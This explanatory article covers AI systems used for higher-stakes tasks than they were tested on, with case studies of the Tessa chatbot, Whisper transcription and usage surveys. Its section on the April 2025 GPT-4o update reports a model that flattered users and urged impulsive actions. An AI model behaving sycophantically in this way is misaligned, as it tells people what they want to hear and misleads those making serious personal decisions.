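# Using AI systems for more consequential tasks than they were tested for

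## What does it mean to use an AI system for more than it was tested for?

People often rely on AI systems for more serious work than anyone tested them on. For example, a company tests a chat assistant on general-knowledge questions and on whether it refuses dangerous requests. A user then asks it whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, or a lawyer has it look for precedents. They use the assistant because it did well on easier tasks and is at hand, not because they want to attack or misuse it. The new use can differ from the tested one in several quite different ways, and how much the earlier tests still show depends on which of these has changed.

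Researchers test an AI system with an evaluation, in which they give it a set of tasks under chosen conditions and score the results. A safety evaluation scores them for harm, for instance by counting dangerous answers. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is essentially prediction. Anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably on future cases. Burden separates a task (finding a way through a maze) from its instances (particular mazes), which evaluators sample from a larger distribution. A score supports predictions about later instances only to the extent that they resemble the sample. Psychologists use the term external validity for whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test.

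Testing is manageable for a system with one job. Someone who builds a model to predict loan defaults can hold back some past loans, run the model on them and compare its predictions with what happened. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the evaluator of such a model knows what to measure and can define in advance the inputs it will receive. Evaluators of general-purpose systems can do neither. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and its makers don't train it for any particular one of them. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite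 tenuous".

Testing every use is not feasible. Users can combine tasks freely (Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin), and the number of test cases needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that makers also cannot foresee every application. New tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do. Some faults may appear only in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example.

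### Stakes, intended use and off-label use

The stakes of using an AI system for a task are how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, whereas a wrong drug dose can kill the patient, which no later correction can undo.

A system's intended use is the purpose its maker says it designed, tested or sells the system for. Legal duties to test a system can depend on its intended use. Off-label use is use for a purpose outside the intended or tested one. The term comes from medicine, where doctors prescribe a drug off-label when they give it for a condition the regulator has not approved it for. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, disagreed about whether health professionals should use AI tools only for their designed purpose. One cited the prescribing of diabetes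 drugs for weight loss as a precedent for flexibility. Another preferred the designed use because it is the one most likely to have been evaluated.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug's label names particular conditions for which the drug was tested in trials, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant may not name any particular use. Off-label use is also not necessarily dangerous. Asking a medical dictation tool for a birthday poem is far outside its intended use but carries very little risk. A hospital can also raise the stakes while using a tool as intended, by removing the second reader who used to check its output.

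### How a change of stakes differs from distribution shift

Test results can become less reliable when the cases a system handles in use differ statistically from the cases in the test. Statisticians have long studied this problem, which they call distribution shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is an input and y is the right answer to it. The first three rows below are standard kinds of shift, and the fourth is a change of stakes.

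| Change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y given x), the right answer to each input | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each right answer is | p(x given y), what cases of each kind look like | A disease spreads, but patients who have it look as they did before |
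| Concept shift | p(y given x), the right answer to each input | p(x), the mix of inputs | A newspaper in another city sorts the same articles into local and world news |
| Change of stakes | What errors cost | p(x, y) and the system's answers | The user of a mushroom-identification app stops captioning photographs with it and starts choosing dinner |

The night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). The disease and newspaper examples come from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which uses the term "prior probability shift" for label shift.

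Suppose people start using the mushroom app to decide what to eat, but it receives the same photographs as before and is right just as often. An error that once produced only a wrong caption can now lead to poisoning. In decision theory, this is a change in the loss function, the rule that assigns a number to how bad each possible outcome of an answer or action is. The probabilities stay the same, so a test that reports only the percentage of correct names would give the same score for both uses. In practice, foragers would soon photograph different mushrooms, the ones that look edible. That would add an input shift, which is a change in the statistical make-up of what people ask or show the system.

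Higher stakes can bring concept shift with them, because institutions often move thresholds when the stakes rise. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a new threshold above which a value counts as positive as an example of concept shift. If a clinic decides that milder symptoms now count as urgent, some right answers have changed and the old answer key is wrong. The key is still correct if the clinic keeps its definition of urgent and the only change is that each missed case does more harm.

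### Three forms of escalation

The simplest way for use to escalate is for people to rely more on the same kind of answer. Someone who used to read an AI assistant's explanation of a rash before seeing a doctor now reads it instead of seeing one. The wording of the question and answer may not have changed at all, which makes this the closest everyday example of a change in stakes alone.

People can also move a system into a new role or field, as when they use a writing assistant for legal research. This usually brings new users and new questions, so the inputs change as well as the stakes. Sometimes the right answer to a familiar question also changes.

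A system can also be given new power to act. An assistant that used to draft emails now sends them, so its errors take effect without a person checking them first. The added tools also make it partly a different system from the one that was tested. In a report on how people might lose control of AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish the deployment context (the intended use case and its environment) from affordances (the means a system has of affecting the world) and permissions (its authorisation to use those means). A firm can change any one of these without changing the others, though Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push toward higher-stakes contexts and broader powers together.

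Most real cases combine these forms. A clinic that connects a chat assistant to its appointment book gives it a new role and new power at once, and the receptionists will probably check its work a little less each month. This gradual change is harder to catch than the single decision to connect the assistant, because nobody decides on it and there is no moment when someone would naturally ask for a new test.

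### The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website from February 2022 until May 2023. University psychologists developed it with NEDA's funding on a platform from the company X2AI, later renamed Cass. They built it to deliver a course of eight scripted conversations, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). Their screening excluded women who appeared to have a disorder already and gave them details of other help, including NEDA's human helpline.

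This version was rule-based, meaning the team wrote its replies in advance. Over six months they reviewed transcripts from 2,409 users, and the most common problem was that users made comments the script did not anticipate. When the bot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply congratulated the user on their hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, but they acknowledge that this still did not address the remark about not eating. They also advised reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program is final, because a later change could introduce new faults.

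*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), a randomised trial, assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, but the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. The chatbot group's odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were roughly twice as high. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how much the women had adopted the thin ideal. The trial tested the chatbot as a prevention course for screened women and did not compare it with a helpline.

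Tessa's role changed in 2023. NEDA had offered it to visitors at risk of eating disorders, but not to people it deemed to have them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). On 31 March, NEDA told its helpline staff that the helpline would close. In a recording obtained for NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023), the board chair speaks of "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, and many of those who contacted it after the pandemic began were suicidal, dealing with abuse or in a medical emergency. Wells (2023) reported that by 24 May the helpline was taking no new calls or messages.

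Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the team that developed Tessa, told NPR that she did not think of the bot as an open-ended tool or a listening ear like the helpline. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), she called it "an entirely different service". She and her colleague C. Barr Taylor had stipulated that it was never intended to replace a helpline, The Conversation reports. NEDA denies that Tessa replaced its helpline. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people may have conflated two separate decisions, while the dismissed staff said that a chatbot had replaced them. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports Thompson's denial alongside NEDA's March notice, which announced a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa. Whatever NEDA intended, closing the helpline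 left the bot as the interactive service in its place.

The system had changed earlier. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so the bot could compose replies that nobody had written or vetted. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true, since a contract can permit upgrades that the client is never told about. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) follows NEDA's account.

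In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. A psychologist who tried the bot got the same weekly target. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots of her conversation and just before the planned transition.

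Doctors told The Wall Street Journal (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023) that such a target is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but inappropriate for someone with anorexia. The same advice would be acceptable on a fitness site. Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend. Many companies would accept that rate, one in a thousand, from a website chatbot, but it is a poor guide to the danger for patients because many of those writing had come to test the bot after reading the news. Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaint to NEDA. But Michigan Public describes screenshots that NEDA passed on in October 2022, in which the bot steered the head of another eating-disorder charity away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws attributed that text to the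 script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

The diet advice of May 2023 seems to have resulted from the change of system. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's exchange and said, in Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, that it appeared to contain AI-generated additions from outside the original program. One published letter, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, objects that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it already contained a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues also call Tessa a hybrid, but the algorithm they describe could not have composed a diet plan. It detected whether a comment was positive or negative so that the bot could give a fitting scripted reply.

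The change of role was a separate risk, and would have been one even with the old script. A program that had thanked a user for the goal of not eating was a doubtful substitute for a helpline volunteer, who might hear such a goal from someone already ill. The trial covered neither the new role nor the move away from the script. Its 700 women had used the scripted version, so the bot withdrawn in 2023 had not been through a trial. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating-disorder care, wrongly cites the suspension as proof that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials.

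## How far has everyday use moved toward serious decisions, and why?

Tessa ended up in a more serious role because a charity closed the service that ran alongside it. Most chat assistants end up in one without any such decision, because their existing users start asking more serious questions. The best evidence on the extent of this shift comes from large US surveys and from the companies that run the assistants, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The number of people asking serious questions has grown enormously, mostly, it seems, because the assistants have more users. The share of questions that are serious has changed much less, as far as anyone can measure.

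### More users or more serious questions?

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published a study of 1.5 million conversations in September 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion a year later. Even if people had kept using it in the same way, the number asking about serious matters, such as a suspicious lump or a lease, would have risen by about 70%.

OpenAI's Signals data series tracks what people type into ChatGPT, which can show whether the mix of questions has changed too. Each month, a language model sorts a million messages from adults on consumer accounts into topics, and no person reads them. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the data files, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) covers the figures for information seeking.

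| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, the category closest to advice, has been the largest every month since March 2025. This is mainly because writing's share fell, as practical guidance's share rose by only two percentage points in 27 months. The category also includes how-to tips, tutoring and brainstorming as well as questions about health and fitness, so its share could hold steady even if the questions in it became more or less serious.

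OpenAI's data leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. Some work may have moved there, so the fall in work-related messages doesn't mean that people stopped using AI for serious work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the data "likely understate business use".

Small changes in these shares deserve little weight. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gave its classifier the same instructions as Signals but sampled differently, taking one message from each conversation. It found that information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in the year to mid-2025. Search Engine Journal points out that Signals shows a rise from 16.7% to 18.3% over the same months. The two samples of the same service therefore differ by about eight points on how much this category grew, which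 is four times the rise in practical guidance.

Health is the serious subject with the best data. OpenAI's policy paper *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare. One in four weekly users, about 200 million people at the time, asked about it in a given week, and more than 40 million asked every day. The category is broad and includes nearly 2 million messages a week in the US about health insurance, such as comparing plans or dealing with a bill. OpenAI's figures cover only one point in time, so they cannot show a trend.

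US surveys suggest that the use of AI for health has grown somewhat faster than chatbot use overall. According to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a news summary of polls from 2026, the health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans used AI for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults had used a chatbot at all, up from 33%. Health use grew by a factor of about 1.7, and chatbot use of any kind by about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the polls asked different questions, but it fits the pattern in OpenAI's logs. Most of the new health use came from new users, and perhaps a little came from existing users asking about health more often.

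Estimates of how much people use AI for health vary considerably by source. In OpenAI's own survey, three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, about twice KFF's monthly figure. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a year of ChatGPT conversations collected from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the US. Health is the largest of its 28 subjects and the main one in a tenth of conversations. That is double OpenAI's 5%, but OpenAI's figure is a share of messages rather than conversations, and people who volunteer their chat histories may not be typical.

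There is much less evidence on legal and financial use. Signals has no separate topic for legal or financial advice, so those questions are scattered across its seven topics. The closest evidence is a separate OpenAI analysis of more than 800,000 work messages, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs*. Among requests that belonged to a particular occupation, 43.5% belonged to one other than the user's own. These included contract review but were most often marketing and engineering tasks, so the legal share could be small.

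The clearest sign of a shift toward advice comes from US workplaces. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work use within a year. Making decisions was the largest single activity, at 21.6%, but that category could include choosing a font as well as choosing a pension provider.

Individual users also branch out over time. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of kinds someone has tried can only go up. OpenAI also doesn't rank the tasks by seriousness, so a user who starts asking about recipes counts the same as one who starts asking about blood tests.

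### Asking for advice and acting on it

Asking an AI system a serious question does not by itself amount to using it for a serious decision. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines three kinds of message by what the user wants. Asking means seeking information or clarification, doing means wanting the assistant to produce something or perform a task, and expressing means sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. In the 2025 study, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

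None of these labels records what the user does next. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact might then phone a pharmacist or just take both. The log is the same either way, because the stakes change only after the conversation ends, when the company running the assistant can't see what happens.

Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that Americans use chatbots to help diagnose themselves, among other reasons, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. WHIO reports that in KFF's poll, 56% of those who regularly use chatbots for health were confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers. Both findings suggest that people rely on the answers, but a person can find an answer helpful without learning whether it was right. These figures also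 don't measure how many people went without a doctor as a result.

OpenAI tells the story of a family that acted on ChatGPT's medical advice. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, has a mother in Indonesia who suddenly lost some of her vision, which the family put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned Santoso that it could be a hypertensive crisis and possible stroke, and her mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. Companies pick examples that ended well, so the story can't show how often such advice helps, but it does show that a family will act on it within hours.

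OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, and suggests that people are looking for help while facilities are closed. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. The company defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, which is 38% of the day, so more than six in ten conversations would fall outside them if people asked at random times. A better sign of reliance may be that many people ask on someone else's behalf, in which case the person who would suffer from a mistake may never see the answer. OpenAI estimates that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026).

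### How users give agents more freedom

With agents, researchers can observe what happens after the request, because the agent's log records its actions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used such logs for the most detailed public study so far, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study drew on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but they could see the customer-built agents' actions only in isolation.

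At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

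Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and more reassuring than the auto-approval figure alone. But the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they might seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more input anyway. And only heavy users reach 750 sessions within a few months. They may have been more willing to auto-approve actions from the start, so the rise in auto-approval may be partly due to other users dropping out.

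Customers' agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. A human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason is that nobody wants to approve several hundred steps one by one. Another may be that complex tasks come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. But complexity isn't the same as high stakes, since a compiler for a hobby project can fail without hurting anyone and a one-line change to a payment system can be very costly.

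Much of the study is reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result before releasing it. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic warns that a single error among the rare risky actions can matter.

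Claude assigned all of these labels because the researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. It estimated how complex each action was, whether a human was involved, and how much risk and autonomy the action carried on scales from 1 to 10. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits. The risk scores are meant only for comparing actions with one another, and some of the comparisons are odd. Agents trading cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2 for risk, while agents answering questions about fire safety averaged 3.6. The scores also leave out much of what determines the stakes, because Claude could see only the log. It could not tell whether a trade was real or part of a test,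 and it could not see checks that a customer carried out later.

The study also predates August 2026, when an automated check replaced the user's approval of each action in new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Users had been approving 97% of the requests anyway (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)).

### How people decide what else to trust it with

A programmer who turns on auto-approval has at least watched the agent do similar work. People often extend trust much further, from one kind of question to another. They can't try an assistant on everything, so they try a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest, much as they would guess that a colleague who knows physics can also do arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of inference the human generalization function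 and tries to measure it.

They begin with what a test score leaves out. An ordinary test draws questions x from a fixed distribution p(x) and checks whether the model f answers each one correctly. Write t(x, f(x)) = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is then the sum over all questions of p(x) · t(x, f(x)). In use, people choose the questions, and they choose according to what they think the model can do. Performance in use is therefore

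Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, given that the user is dealing with model f. A better model can raise this sum by getting more answers right. It can also lower it, by leading people to ask things it can't do.

Their example uses two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. On any fixed test, the second model scores at least as well as the first. But a user who sees the first model fail at everything else will give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees the second handle hard calculus may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If each user has 100 questions in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus and 100 in multivariable calculus, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong,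 and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model's accuracy in use is therefore 67%, compared with 100% for the first.

Whether the user is worse off depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, the user is still better off with the second model, because it gave twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer does more harm, the user would have done better with the weaker model. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that when one model gets right everything another does, and neither is perfect or useless, there is always some way of choosing questions that gives the weaker model higher accuracy in use.

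To find out how people generalise from one AI answer to another, researchers ran an online survey using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and economics to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 judgments. People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so later rounds favoured pairs more likely to prompt a revision. BERT, a small language model, could partly predict the revisions from the text. People were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

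People drew some inferences about the model that would have been sensible about a person but turned out to be wrong. After Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly named what Hume thought morality rests on, but could not tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

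The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched what each model got right. They used a weight, α, to vary how much a misplaced expectation of success counted. A person with weight α should use the model only when at least α/(1 + α) sure that it will be right, which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% level, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. At the 99% level it came last with 0.379, and the small model Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that this matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

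This last result is weaker than it sounds. The gap between first and last is only 0.013, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and are reported without margins of error. This step also used BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. The scoring does not reward GPT-4 for making fewer mistakes, because it divides each model's result by the highest score that model could have reached. At the 99% level, the score is close to the average doubt people would feel about a model's wrong answers. Read that way, people would have been a little over 60% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and about as confident in Alpaca's. The data therefore support a more modest claim, that people could foresee a much better model's errors no more easily than a poor model's.

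The ranking is now out of date, since all eight models date from 2023 or earlier and current ones answer most of these benchmark questions correctly. The researchers also expected the way people draw conclusions about AI to change as they learned more about it. They tested only what people conclude from a single answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. Other work supports the idea that people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024) found in experiments that when people predict how well an AI will do overall, they give a lot of weight to success on tasks humans find hard and failure on tasks humans find easy. This suggests that a user who has watched an assistant write a good legal-sounding letter would be too ready to trust it on legal questions.

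### How organisations extend use

Organisations also have their own reasons for this shift, most of them ordinary. Small companies often have no specialist to ask, and The Decoder reports that workers at smaller firms are more likely to use ChatGPT for tasks from another profession. A family doctor in the small town of Miles City, Montana, uses an AI scribe built on OpenAI's models to draft her visit notes. OpenAI says the scribe saves her time on data entry and billing, leaving her more time for patients who have travelled for hours.

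Doctors at first used AI mostly for paperwork. In an American Medical Association survey cited by OpenAI, the share of US physicians using AI for at least one purpose rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. The share using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose eight points to 21%, while the share using it to help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. Doctors were largely being cautious, but a mistake in a visit note can still harm a patient, because the next doctor may prescribe from it.

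The best-known example is Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and build on. In its documentation, OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains such as decision-making, where inaccuracies could lead to flawed outcomes. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper to transcribe and summarise patients' visits.

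Whisper sometimes writes down sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested, and classed 38% of the inventions as harmful, for instance because they added violence or false claims about people. An error like this is mostly a nuisance in podcast captions, but in a medical record it could add a symptom the patient never had. Nabla told the Associated Press that it had adapted the model to medical language and that clinicians had to check and approve the notes. But its tool deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the recording.

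The 1% rate can't be applied to Nabla's tool, because the recordings came from a research collection that includes many speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, and Nabla had altered the model. Moving from general transcription to the clinic changed the system and the inputs as well as the stakes. The case does show how a maker's warning can have less effect once another company turns the model into a product. OpenAI addressed its warning to developers, but the hospitals bought a finished product from Nabla to save their doctors an hour of typing.

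Moving to more serious uses takes even less of a decision when the new capability is added to a product the organisation already has. In November 2026 OpenAI gave its chat product for health organisations agents that can operate healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A hospital that adopted the product to answer questions can now get an agent from the same supplier without searching for one and comparing rivals, which would normally prompt someone to ask for test results.

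### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also fall behind their users, and OpenAI has described how this happened to it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered them but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

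OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide or health. Finally, it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old version. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the model.

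No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release. Its evaluations of invented facts and deception mostly tracked progress over time and did not block a launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

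Near the end of its account, OpenAI admits that users had begun to bring ChatGPT very personal problems, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work, but the company said it would become a more meaningful part of that work. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was. The account is still unusual evidence because a developer with access to the logs says that its users had moved to more serious questions and that it had not updated its tests to match.

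But the model had changed along with the stakes. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So even a perfect test of the earlier GPT-4o on personal advice would not have covered the version released in April.

The growth in personal advice also made the fault more harmful, because undeserved praise can do far more damage when someone plans to stop taking medication than when they have written a poem. It made one of the tests less reliable too. Asking users which version they prefer works tolerably well for birthday toasts, where the main aim is to please the reader. But someone deciding whether to break with their family may well give a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI had used those ratings both in training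 the model and in deciding to release it.

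## Can a test lose its relevance when the inputs stay the same?

OpenAI had changed GPT-4o by the time users were bringing it more personal problems, and Tessa had gained a text generator before the helpline closed. Such changes make it hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the higher stakes alone. A calculation can isolate the effect of the stakes by keeping the test's questions and answers the same and changing only how much harm each error does. Even then, an earlier test can lose most of its relevance, because every test score depends on a choice about how much weight to give each error.

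### The loss function behind a test score

The expected loss of a system is the average cost of its answers in a given use:

L(f) = Σ p(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f is the system, and p(x, y) is the share of uses in which someone gives it input x and the right answer is y. The loss function ℓ measures how bad the answer f(x) is in such a case. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw a sample of cases, run the system on them and average the losses.

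In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions that together make this average a good estimate. The test cases must be independent of the system (for instance, developers must not have trained it on them), they must be drawn independently from the single distribution the estimate is about, and there must be enough of them. But the estimate holds only for the loss function the testers used. Most tests use the simplest one, which assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so L is the error rate.

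Suppose an assistant is wrong 1% of the time and each error does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 units per use. Now suppose people begin to rely on the same answers for something more serious, and 5% of the errors do 100,000 units of harm each, for example because someone takes the wrong dose of a drug. The expected harm rises to 0.01 × (0.05 × 100,000 + 0.95 × 1), or about 50 units per use. This is about 5,000 times as much as before, even though the assistant gets the same questions and answers just as many of them correctly.

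A company that compared incoming questions with those in the test would find no change here, because p(x, y) is the same as before. The error rate is also still 1%, so checking a random sample of answers wouldn't reveal the problem unless the checkers recorded how much harm each error did.

A change in stakes can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose model A makes more errors than model B, but all of A's errors are trivial, while a tenth of B's are severe. B may then be the better choice when the stakes are low, and A when they are high.

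| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial errors | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Severe errors | 0% | 0.1% |
| Loss if every error costs 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Loss if a severe error costs 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.009 |

An accuracy test favours B by two to one. At the higher stakes, B's loss is about 50 times A's.

Figures like 1,000 and 100,000 are made up, and many people object to putting a number on a death at all. But choosing between these two models doesn't require an exact figure. A is the better choice if a severe error is more than 11 times as bad as a trivial one, because 0.009 + 0.001 × 11 = 0.02. Most people would agree that a poisoning is more than 11 times as bad as a wrong caption.

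*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weighted real models' errors by how much harm they would do. Of its 15,000 questions, a model should answer half and decline the other half, for instance because key information is missing. AI judges compared the questions four at a time, picking the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and these choices determined how heavily an error on each question counted. Twenty models then received a utility score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73.

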